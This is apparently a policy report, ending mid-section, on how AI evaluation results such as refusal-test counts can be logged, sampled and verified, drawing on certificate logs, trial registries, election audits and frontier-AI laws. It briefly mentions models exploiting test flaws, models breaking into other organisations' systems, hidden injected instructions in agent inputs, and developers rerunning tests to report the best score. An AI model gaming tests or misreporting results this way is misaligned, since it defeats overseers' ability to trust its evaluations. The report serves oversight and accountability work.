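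The same formula applies to the refusal test. Suppose a buyer starts out thinking the developer's record is equally likely to have no errors or six. Reading 30 of the 600 transcripts without finding an error should raise her confidence that the record has no errors from 50% to 58%, and reading 235 without finding one should raise it to 95%. In the padded log of 6,000, reading 30 would raise it only to 51%.

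How much of a record a reader should check depends on how much she would lose by relying on a bad one. Bańka and Chudziak show that if relying on a good record gains V and relying on a bad one loses L, she should accept the record only if she believes it is good with probability at least L ÷ (V + L). If she would lose four times as much from a bad record as she would gain from a good one, she needs to be at least 80% sure. In their example with two false claims, that means checking 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, so the number of checks has to grow roughly in proportion to the size of the record.

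The problem is much smaller if the number of errors grows with the record. When a fifth of the claims in each unreliable collection were false, belief after a pass fell only from 82% to 76% as the collections grew. Padding mainly helps a developer whose record contains a few very serious errors. The simulated readers never misjudged a claim, so real checks would probably be less informative than these figures suggest.

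Bańka and Chudziak recommend checking more of a longer document or limiting its length. Another defence is to label the requests in each log entry by type. The critic can then ignore the 5,400 easy requests and sample only the difficult ones, where errors are more likely. Buyers could also ask for a separate compliance rate for each type, which would remove the developer's reason to add easy requests.

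### AI readers and their mistakes

AI models can read every transcript cheaply when the transcripts are short. If each of the 600 transcripts has 250 tokens and the model needs 750 tokens of instructions to read each one, one pass takes 600,000 tokens. At $5 per million tokens, that costs $3, while a person would take 40 hours and cost $2,400. For 600 agent transcripts of a million tokens each, one pass would cost $3,000, and a critic may need several passes to refine the instructions.

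Judged against the human reviewers' verdicts, the AI readers in the airline study made many mistakes. GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but wrongly flagged 12 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and wrongly flagged nine. At least six of the 29 tasks that both models flagged were sound, so requiring the models to agree would not have eliminated the false flags.

False alarms matter more when real errors are rare. Half of the airline tasks were faulty, so most flags were right. In the refusal test, only six of 600 transcripts are mis-scored. A reader with Sonnet's error rates would catch nearly all six but also flag about 214 correct transcripts. The critic would have to read about 220 transcripts herself, only slightly fewer than the 235 in a random check. She would, however, find nearly every error instead of two or three.

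Judging whether a reply gives harmful help may be easier than interpreting an airline's cancellation policy. If the AI reader wrongly flagged only 2% of the correct transcripts, the critic would have about 18 to read. The whole check would cost about $75 and take her little more than an hour, compared with $2,350 for reading all the replies marked as refusals.

She cannot know which of these cases applies until she has tested the AI reader against people. Kirgis and colleagues advise running this test on transcripts that were not used to write the instructions. They add that the acceptable error rate depends on the purpose. Someone looking for a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a database, can tolerate false alarms because a person can quickly check each one, but estimating how often a model complies requires few false alarms and few misses.

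An AI reader may also share the blind spots of the AI grader it is checking. If the developer's grader and the critic's reader are the same model, a disguised harmful answer that fooled one will probably fool the other, so their agreement would prove little. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* audited its own automatic grader, partly by having people grade answers blind, and found that several of its conclusions depended on the choice of grader.

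Inexpensive AI review also makes it cheaper to attack a true claim. A hostile critic could spend $3 and publish all 214 false alarms as "suspected errors". At four minutes each, the developer would need more than 14 hours to answer them. Kirgis and colleagues required their AI readers to cite specific evidence from the transcript for every verdict. If audiences expect the same of critics, they can ignore any flag without a citation and check the others by reading a few lines for each.

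## How public records changed disputes over certificates, drug trials and elections

No direct test exists in AI, but older fields offer some evidence of how public records affect disputes. Website certificates, drug trials and elections have all had public records for years, and critics have used them to make both true and false accusations. The certificate disputes are the closest comparison because they involve the same kind of append-only log.

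### Symantec's test certificates

In January 2015, the certificate authority Symantec accounted for more than 30% of valid website certificates. That September, Google found an entry in the public logs for a google.com certificate that it had never requested. According to SecurityWeek, the certificate came from Thawte, which Symantec owned. It was in the logs because Chrome had begun to require logging for certificates with the strictest identity checks. Google could tell that the certificate was unauthorised without an investigation because it knew which certificates it had ordered.

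Symantec replied that its staff had been testing and had issued 23 test certificates, covering five organisations, without the domain owners' knowledge. One of the five was the browser maker Opera, whose *Misissued certificates* says the company heard about its own certificates a week after Google did. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) recounts that Google found several more questionable certificates in a few minutes using only the logs. Google passed them to the other companies that decide which authorities to trust, so that those companies could check for themselves. Symantec audited itself again and announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

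Symantec had all its own records and still gave a wrong total, which outsiders disproved at almost no cost. But they could not get the true total from the logs, because most of Symantec's certificates did not have to be logged in 2015. The larger figures came from the company's second audit. Google's first sanction addressed this gap by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016. Otherwise, Chrome might show visitors a warning.

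A log entry could prove what Symantec had signed, but people still needed a written rule to decide whether it was wrong. *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of Symantec's failures kept by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, notes that the industry allowed test certificates for unregistered domains until April 2014. Symantec explained that most of its bad certificates came from continuing this practice after the rule changed. In February 2016 it logged a *pre-certificate*, the version an authority submits to the logs before issuing the real one, that used the outdated hash function SHA-1. Symantec at first seemed to argue that a faulty pre-certificate did not count as a faulty certificate. The logging standard treats the two as equivalent, and Symantec later conceded the point.

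### Why 127 certificates became 30,000

On 19 January 2017, Andrew Ayer, a researcher who also tracks log failures, reported finding about 270 suspicious certificates in the logs. They came from several authorities, and all contained the word "test" or "example".

Ayer's report on Symantec, which Wilson, in *Symantec*, copied into Mozilla's public bug tracker, linked each accusation to a log entry. The evidence was conclusive for four certificates covering example.com, because Ayer asked the domain's owner, the internet body ICANN, which confirmed that it had not authorised them. He could not realistically ask the owners of the other domains, so he relied on circumstantial evidence in the certificates. Two of them each covered the same eleven domains, such as test1.com and test2.com, most of which belonged to unrelated owners who were unlikely to have ordered a certificate together. Others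 named an organisation called "test" in "test, Korea".

Symantec confirmed that 127 of the certificates were its own. *Issue T*, the company's account of the episode, traces all of them to CrossCert, a Korean partner that checked applicants and issued certificates on Symantec's behalf. Symantec cut off CrossCert's access the same day and the next day revoked the 31 certificates that were still valid.

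The usual safeguards had failed for all 127 certificates. Symantec's software had flagged the requests, but CrossCert's managers overrode the flags. CrossCert's auditors had issued a clean report for July 2015 to June 2016, but all 127 certificates dated from before June 2012 or after June 2016. The auditors had also left some of CrossCert's work out of their sample to save money, according to Symantec, and had not disclosed this in their report. Symantec also offered its customers a service that monitored the logs for suspicious certificates. Ayer, working independently, did not need cooperation from the company or the auditors.

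Two months later, Google proposed to stop trusting Symantec's certificates, saying that at least 30,000 were faulty. Symantec called this exaggerated and misleading. In a statement reproduced by SecurityWeek, the company said the problem involved "127 certificates – not 30,000" and that no consumer had been harmed.

The two companies seem to have been counting different things. The 127 certificates had visible faults, while the 30,000 were issued by CrossCert and three other partners that Symantec had not supervised properly. Many of the 30,000 may have been accurate, but outsiders could not tell whether Symantec or a partner had checked a given certificate. Symantec also admitted that CrossCert had documented its checks badly. Symantec therefore had to repeat CrossCert's checks on certificates still in use and review all of the other partners' paperwork.

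The logs made Symantec's false count easy to disprove but did little to show which certificates were accurate, because they recorded each certificate without the identity check behind it. Similarly, if an AI developer logged only its total of 12 compliances in 600 requests and a critic proved a single grading error, the developer would have no public evidence that the other 599 verdicts were sound.

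### Punishing a large authority

Google could punish Symantec because most websites need Chrome to accept their certificates. It was slow to do so because many websites depended on Symantec. Firefox's usage data showed that Symantec certificates accounted for 42% of the browser's certificate checks, although Google thought busy sites inflated this figure. Removing trust overnight would have produced so many warnings that users might have learned to ignore them. If only one browser had acted, people would probably have blamed that browser.

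Google first planned to accept Symantec certificates for shorter and shorter periods. In the public discussion, one website owner objected that this would hurt more than 30,000 innocent bystanders. Another commenter replied that the bystanders should blame Symantec and buy their certificates elsewhere. Symantec complained that Google had singled it out even though Ayer's search had implicated several authorities.

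Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out the final terms. Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 from around April 2018, and all certificates from Symantec's old systems from around October 2018. Symantec meanwhile agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, another certificate authority. Firefox adopted a similar timetable, and Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* later confirmed that Chrome had carried out the plan in stages.

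The last stage came twenty-one months after Ayer's post. Thousands of website owners had to replace certificates that were probably accurate, though those with newer certificates had about six months longer. The cut-off was June 2016, which was also the date from which Google had required Symantec to log everything. Chromium's stated reason, however, was that the many known problems made the older certificates the riskiest.

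Mozilla also had evidence that it did not act on before the public logs became part of the dispute. Symantec's own audit reports for 2015 disclosed that unauthorised employees could issue certificates and that the company had failed to review its system logs. Mozilla received those reports without objecting, and later considered it unreasonable to punish Symantec for their contents alone.

### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

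By 2025 the major browsers required logging for all certificates, yet twelve false ones went unchallenged for up to a year and a half. The false certificates covered 1.1.1.1, the address of a free service that the internet company Cloudflare runs to look up where websites are. Someone who held one and could intercept a user's traffic might have posed as that service and seen which sites the user visited.

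Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives a full timeline of the certificates that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina revoked five within about half an hour of issuing them, so either its staff noticed the mistake each time or revocation was part of the test. Three were still valid when somebody reported the problem on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. The oldest of those three had been publicly visible for more than three months.

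Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice the problem, because it runs certificate logs and offers its customers alerts about suspicious certificates for their domains. But its alert system ignored certificates for numeric addresses like 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare also had too many names and legitimate certificates for staff to review by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. The unfiltered alerts were so noisy that it had not switched them on for all its own domains.

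Cloudflare was slow to respond even after the certificates were discovered. Two people reported them through its official channel for security problems, but staff misjudged both reports. The company reacted only when a report reached a public mailing list. It then declared an incident within 70 minutes and notified Fina and Microsoft eight minutes later. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning.

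Fewer software makers could punish Fina than could punish Symantec. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's systems never had. Mozilla had no trust to withdraw. In a discussion that began with *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), a Mozilla representative pointed out that Fina had never been part of Mozilla's programme.

Cloudflare checked every logged certificate for its names and found no other unauthorised ones, but this check could not find unlogged certificates. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that use a service like 1.1.1.1 do not, so Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. The logs also could not show whether anyone had misused the certificates. Fina said it had kept the secret keys in its own systems and destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack but could not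 rule one out.

Strict enforcement also hurts honest authorities. Ayer reports in *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* that in one week he detected 16 authorities that had mishandled a change in how the logs work. They had issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected, so visitors to the affected sites would have seen a warning that their connection was not private. An AI buyer that automatically refused any claim without a valid log entry would sometimes reject true claims because of clerical errors like these.

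### Registered drug trials and switched outcomes

Drug researchers can report the luckiest of several outcomes, much as a developer can report the luckiest of several runs. A trial of a useless drug might test ten outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and hospital visits, with a 5% chance of a false positive on each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%.

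Researchers use trial registries to state their main outcome publicly before they enrol patients. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required trials to be registered at the start as a condition of publication.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Trials published before 2000 often reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, while later trials rarely did. Registration may have caused this drop by stopping researchers from choosing flattering outcomes. But trials were not randomly assigned to be registered, so other changes over the same years could also explain it. For example, ordinary heart treatment improved, which left new drugs less room to do better. The comparison also cannot identify which of the older positive results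 were false.

Registration made individual discrepancies between a trial's planned and reported outcomes easy to prove. The COMPare project, led by the doctor and writer Ben Goldacre, took new trials from five leading medical journals and compared the outcomes in each article with those in the registry or the trial's protocol. Most of the articles left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. A reader could repeat each comparison from the two documents, without access to patients' data.

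Getting the articles corrected was much harder. COMPare sent the journals a letter about each misreported trial. Some journals published the letters, but others rejected every one they received, and some editors disputed the project's methods. The journals could demand a correction, but that meant admitting that their own reviewers had missed the problem. They were stricter about requiring registration than about making articles match the registry entry, perhaps because it is easy to see whether a trial has a registration number.

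Researchers who kept to their registered plan can easily refute an accusation that they picked a convenient outcome by pointing to the dated entry. The defence is weaker for those who changed the plan for a good reason, before seeing any results, but didn't record the change and its date. Without that record, their article looks the same as one in which outcomes were switched to hide a failure.

### Paper ballots and the Georgia count

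Elections are the most direct test of how much work it takes to refute false accusations, because the loudest accusations are often false and officials have to answer them. Paper ballots let officials check the machines' totals by hand, and statistical sampling can reduce the number of ballots they need to read.

A *risk-limiting audit* checks a random sample of paper ballots and continues to a full hand count if the sample is not convincing. Suppose candidate A leads B by ten percentage points and officials can compare each paper ballot with the machine's record of it. One misread ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, one taken from B and one given to A, so if B actually won, the machine misread at least 5% of the ballots. The chance that 60 randomly chosen ballots would all match is then at most 0.95⁶⁰, or under 5%. If A leads by only 0.2 points, misreading 0.1% of the ballots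 could have changed the result, and officials need a sample of about 3,000.

In November 2020 Joe Biden narrowly won Georgia, and Donald Trump and his supporters alleged fraud, including fraud involving the voting machines. The state had planned a risk-limiting audit. Its machines did not support the efficient comparison described above, and the small margin would have required an unwieldy sample, so officials counted all the presidential ballots by hand. They found ballots that several counties had missed, but including these only slightly reduced Biden's lead. A machine recount that Trump requested also confirmed that Biden had won.

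The hand count could have exposed a false total, and it did expose real mistakes. It was strong evidence against the charge that machines had miscounted. It could not refute claims that ineligible people had voted, because a ballot does not identify the voter. It also could not show that each ballot matched the voter's choice, because most people who voted in person in Georgia used ballot-printing touchscreens of the kind that Appel, DeMillo and Stark had criticised earlier that year.

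Many doubters did not change their minds, and national polls kept finding that most Republicans did not accept Biden's victory as legitimate. These polls cannot isolate the effect of the count, since respondents outside Georgia may never have heard of it and might have been even more sceptical without it. An experiment by Nicolas Berlinski and colleagues (2021) offers better evidence on the related question of whether fact-checks restore confidence. Participants who read unsubstantiated claims of fraud in an earlier US election became less confident in elections, and adding fact-checks did not measurably undo the damage. However, observers from both parties can watch a hand count, so they don't have to take somebody's word for the result as they would with a fact-check.

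The count may have mattered more to people who had to make decisions. Georgia's Republican officials certified the result and defended it in public, and courts rejected the lawsuits that tried to overturn it. In 2023, Fox News paid to settle a defamation suit by Dominion, which made Georgia's voting machines, and a jury ordered Trump's former lawyer Rudy Giuliani to pay damages to two Georgia election workers he had falsely accused. Accusers who expect such penalties have to weigh them, but these came years after the false claims had spread.

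### Where the comparisons with AI evaluation fail

The table sets out the differences that matter most for a disputed evaluation result.

| | Certificates | Drug trials | Elections | AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can recognise a false record | The domain's owner | Anyone who compares the registry with the article | Officials and observers at a hand count | Someone who can read the transcripts |
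| Who creates the evidence | The authority | The researchers | Voters, sometimes through a machine | Usually the developer |
| What a secret extra attempt costs | Little, but browsers reject the result | Years of work and many patients | It is practically impossible | Sometimes less than a dollar |
| Who can act on a finding | Browser makers | Journals and drug regulators | Election officials and courts | Buyers and regulators, if they choose to |

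The comparison with certificates fails mainly because an evaluation has no equivalent of the domain owner, who can recognise a false entry on sight. Ayer could also search for words like "test", but a harmful reply that the grader marked as a refusal may contain no such clue. The three faults in Cloudflare's monitoring would be harder to fix for evaluations, because the people designing a filter would first have to specify what a wrong entry looks like.

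Evaluations also lack a gatekeeper like the browsers, and software libraries show why that matters. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that Maven Central, the main library of Java packages, requires publishers to sign what they upload. The equivalent library for Python made signatures optional, few publishers used them, and many of their signatures could not be checked. Its maintainers eventually removed the feature.

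Trial registries work partly because a trial is hard to hide. It needs hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients, so researchers can rarely run ten and register the best. The developer in the refusal test can run its 600 requests ten times in an afternoon, and the computing may cost less than two dollars. A registry copied from medicine would therefore catch switched thresholds and dropped requests, but would be much less effective at detecting secret runs. However, a sceptic with access to the model can repeat an AI test quickly and cheaply, while repeating a drug trial takes years.

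Elections differ from AI evaluations because the evidence comes from millions of voters and stays in the custody of officials whom both parties watch. A developer usually produces and stores its own transcripts, so recounting the scores can confirm the arithmetic but not that the transcripts are genuine. Two careful counts of the same ballots should also agree almost exactly, whereas a model's replies vary from one run to the next.

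## Laws, agreements and bodies that call for evaluation records

Browser makers pushed certificate authorities to log certificates publicly by rejecting any that were not logged. A legislature could similarly require developers to log a model's evaluations before releasing it. So far, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have instead required the largest developers to document how they test for severe risks and to disclose some results, usually as a summary.

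### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the model for the other state laws. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. The law defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a *frontier AI framework* explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all of this in a system card.

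A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing more than $1 billion of damage. Phishing emails aimed at pensioners are very unlikely to meet that threshold, so the developer could probably leave the refusal test out of its report. If the 600 requests had asked for help with a biological weapon, the developer would have to publish a summary, but "the model complied with 12 of 600 requests" might be enough.

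The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The retention rule seems to cover only what the developer removed from a published document. If the summary never included the 600 transcripts, the act does not expressly require the developer to keep them.

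New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has the same revenue threshold, grounds for redaction and five-year rule as SB 53 (New York State Senate, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Earlier drafts required third-party audits, but the final act does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

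Illinois became the first state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the act takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) adds that the act sets rules for accessing, retaining and publishing audit results.

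The law firm Akerman says the auditors will determine whether developers follow their own stated protocols. An auditor might therefore confirm that the developer ran the refusal test its framework promised, without checking the count of 12 responses in which the model complied.

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026 but still does not require developers to hire one. From 2029, the first law, AB 1405, will allow only registered auditors to check compliance with the state's AI laws. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must give its client a signed and dated report that discloses any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. The auditor must keep the report, and any documents needed to show the basis of its results, for at least ten years. Those documents could settle a later dispute, but the act entitles only the client to the report.

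The second law, SB 813, creates a category of state-approved auditors called *independent verification organisations*. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), they must report on their methods every year and may not accept payment that depends on their findings. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer could therefore use an audit to make its claim harder to discredit in court, but its opponent could still challenge the audit.

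### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their testing and its results, and to give these records to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers whose models pose a *systemic risk* must also evaluate those models and document attempts to make them misbehave. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a safety framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

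Under the code, signatories also send the office a report on each such model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the grader had wrongly marked 48 of 600 replies as refusals, five samples would have about a 34% chance of including one of them, compared with 99% for 50 samples. The office can ask for more samples, but the developer draws them, so the office has to trust that they are random.

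Article 12 of the Act requires *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to log events automatically while in operation. It does not require logs of evaluations. The EU has postponed the first of these duties to 2 December 2027.

### The requirements compared

The table compares the main requirements for evaluation records.

| Law | What someone must keep or publish | For how long | Who may see it | Tamper-evident? | Penalty for falsehood |
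|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer: a public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Five years for redacted information | The public; a state office also receives summaries about internal use | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California AB 1405 | Auditor: its report and the documents behind it | At least ten years | The audited company | No | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
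| California SB 813 | Approved auditor: a yearly summary of its methods | Five years for redacted information | A state agency and the legislature | No | Possible loss of approval |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer: much the same as SB 53 | Five years for redacted information | The public; a state office also receives summaries about internal use | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
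| Illinois SB 315 | Developer: a public framework, summaries of risk assessments and yearly audit results | The act sets rules for audit results | The public and state agencies, depending on the document | Not among the listed requirements | Fines, with a separate maximum for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code | Developer: documentation of tests and results, and sometimes a public summary | Ten years after release, under the code | The AI Office | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

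None of these laws appears to require a public tamper-evident log of evaluations. SB 53 and the RAISE Act come closest by requiring developers to publish documents online. A developer that quietly edited its summary from "60 of 600" to "12 of 600" might break the ban on false statements, but a critic would need an old copy of the page to prove it.

The same problem affects changes to safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They warn that without change logs, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate revision from backtracking. California and New York now require a developer to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. But the developer makes the initial decision about which changes are material, and neither law expressly requires it to keep the old version online.

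Regulators may be able to require logging without a new law. New York's act gives rulemaking powers to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. In California, a state agency will write the criteria for approved auditors and the procedures for suspending those that fail to keep adequate documentation. Either body could require a hash of each report to be recorded in a public log, which would cost developers and auditors very little and keep redacted material secret.

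### False statements and vague promises

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. If a developer published "12 of 600" as its biological-weapons test result although it had counted 60, only California's Attorney General could sue for the fine, and would have to prove the true count and overcome a defence of good faith. Both would be easier if the developer had logged its transcripts as the test produced them. An honest developer whose grader had made mistakes could use the same log to show that the published figure matched the grader's verdicts at the time.

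The act also protects employees who assess critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, which makes inside evidence easier to obtain. New York's final act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState.

The fines are small for companies of this size. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue. One such fine would not deter a false claim that earned the developer $10 million, even if detection were certain. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for later violations, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50 (2026). The EU's limit of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover. Developers also risk lawsuits and lost customers, and a single dispute could involve several violations, so the maximum fine understates what they might lose.

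California can also fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but a critic can prove the failure only if the framework contains specific commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many companies define thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", and write only that they "may consider" an action such as pausing development.

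The scores depend partly on the researchers' judgement, and they measure companies' promises rather than their conduct. Still, the difference in wording matters in a dispute. A transcript log could prove that a company broke a promise to release a model only if the model complies with fewer than 3% of requests, but even a complete log would leave room for argument if the company had promised to release it only when the risk is acceptable.

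*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment, says SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. It concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation system. Akerman, however, argued before Illinois's act was signed that neither California nor New York yet had a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its framework. The text of SB 53 supports Akerman's point about California, because it gives the state summaries and incident reports but no express right to inspect transcripts.

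Some of what the states receive will also stay hidden from the public. In Illinois, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). New York has the same deadline, and California allows 15 days. California and New York exempt these reports and the summaries about internal use from their public records laws. California will publish anonymised totals from 2027, and New York from 2028.

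### The undisclosed federal framework

On 4 August 2026 the news site Axios reported that the White House would not release its updated framework for voluntary testing of frontier models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticises this decision in Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. The public will not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria a model has to meet, which "trusted partners" get early access or how the government reaches its conclusions.

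Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework under freedom of information law and sued to obtain it. The government released 132 pages in September but blacked out nearly everything of interest, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* by the AI critic Marcus (2026). The pages revealed little except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

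There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed test of hacking ability could help an attacker, as Londoño accepts, and a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. California's legislature justified the secrecy provisions in SB 53 by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Companies may also be more candid with officials if their competitors can't read the results.

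These reasons justify hiding test questions and unfixed weaknesses, but they are much less persuasive for hiding the definition of a covered model or the general criteria. Londoño therefore recommends targeted restrictions. He adds that secrecy invites suspicion of favouritism whether the government approves a model or blocks it. Officials would have no public evidence to defend a sound decision, and critics would have nothing specific to challenge in a bad one. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, argues that such secrecy encourages corruption and allows mistakes that openness could have prevented.

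The government could reduce the problem, without revealing any criteria, by logging a salted hash of the framework after each revision. If a court later ordered the framework's release, readers could check that officials had not rewritten the criteria after deciding on a particular model. They could also count the revisions. Until the release, outsiders still could not judge whether the criteria made sense.

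On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Hiring an auditor does not in itself give the public any evidence, and the accord sets no fine for breaking the pledge.

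### Embedded evaluators and what they may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to work more with outside evaluators after the incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that it would bring in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture to work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has expressed interest in a similar arrangement.

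Those incidents show why such access could help. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the laboratories for disclosing them but points out that outsiders could not discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. An embedded evaluator could also notice test runs that the developer never registered, which a public log cannot reveal. In the refusal test, she could see that the result of 7 compliances was the lowest of ten, watch the next run and countersign its log entry.

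An embedded evaluator would help outside critics only if she could publish what she found. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that evaluators' new access produces useful results. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with AI companies or what their reports include. Some publish full reports on their own websites, while others' findings may reach the public only through the developer's system card. An embedded evaluator's contract should at least let her publish the number of runs, the count for each and a list of any material she was refused, with dangerous details removed.

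Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted the AEF-1 standard, which includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. One disclosure under the standard covers tests of OpenAI's Astra model by SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do in biology. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five and SecureBio received four, so SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. The disclosure gives readers a reason to treat a reassuring result with caution.

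Independence is also a problem. Accenture has a separate business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools by companies, and neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict. METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because it gets access to unreleased models and to computing it doesn't fully pay for. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies hold all the bargaining power, and that changing this would take a law that requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be. Illinois's audits will only partly meet this demand, because they are meant to check whether developers follow their own protocols.

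Publishing a finding does not guarantee that a developer will act on it. In November 2026, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the company had not publicly documented any specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard, that it attributed to the finding. In a wider group of 211 adverse findings, the study found effects on policy in 40 cases, only one of which involved binding action.

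Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, so the share of risks they ignored may be lower than 86%. The figure does show how rarely outsiders can verify a response. A public log could link each finding to the developer's reply and to any later test of the fix. A developer that had acted could then prove it, and critics could point to findings still unanswered after a set period. The study itself recommends formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up, modelled on oversight in fields such as drugs, energy and finance.

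### Gray Swan's public tracker

Evaluators can also publish results without a legal requirement or a developer's permission. On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, an open record of safety results for frontier models. Its 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with Nvidia, cover risks such as help with chemical and biological weapons and malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. One benchmark measures how often models exploit flaws in a test instead of doing the task. Recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%.

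Gray Swan pays for these public evaluations, controls what it publishes and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private model testing to some of the AI companies it ranks. Publishing the underlying results is a stronger safeguard than the policy, because critics can examine the evidence themselves.

Gray Swan describes the tracker as publicly accessible, but its launch announcement does not call it append-only or mention hashes, signed checkpoints or witnesses. Without evidence of such safeguards, it is reasonable to assume that Gray Swan could revise or remove a result. If a rate changed from 9.5% to 5.9% next year, a critic without an earlier copy might be unable to tell whether Gray Swan had corrected an error, repeated the test or given in to pressure from a developer, and Gray Swan would find it equally hard to defend an honest correction.

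Outsiders could supply part of the missing protection. Gray Swan publishes the results under a Creative Commons licence, so others may examine and cite them. A university could download them each day and enter a hash of its copy in a public log. This would establish the date of the university's copy, but Gray Swan could still deny having published that version. If several independent archives logged matching copies, a denial would be much less believable. It would be simpler for Gray Swan to sign each release and log the hash itself, which would take a few seconds and leave the tracker's public results as open as they are now.

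## What a sound record leaves open to dispute

Suppose the developer commits to its plan, runs the refusal test once in sealed hardware and publishes every transcript. Every hash, signature and proof checks out, and independent readers agree that the grader applied its rule correctly to all 600 replies. Nobody can reasonably deny that this model complied with 12 of these 600 requests, but people can still disagree about what that count means for anyone who uses the model.

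### Whether the test supports the claim

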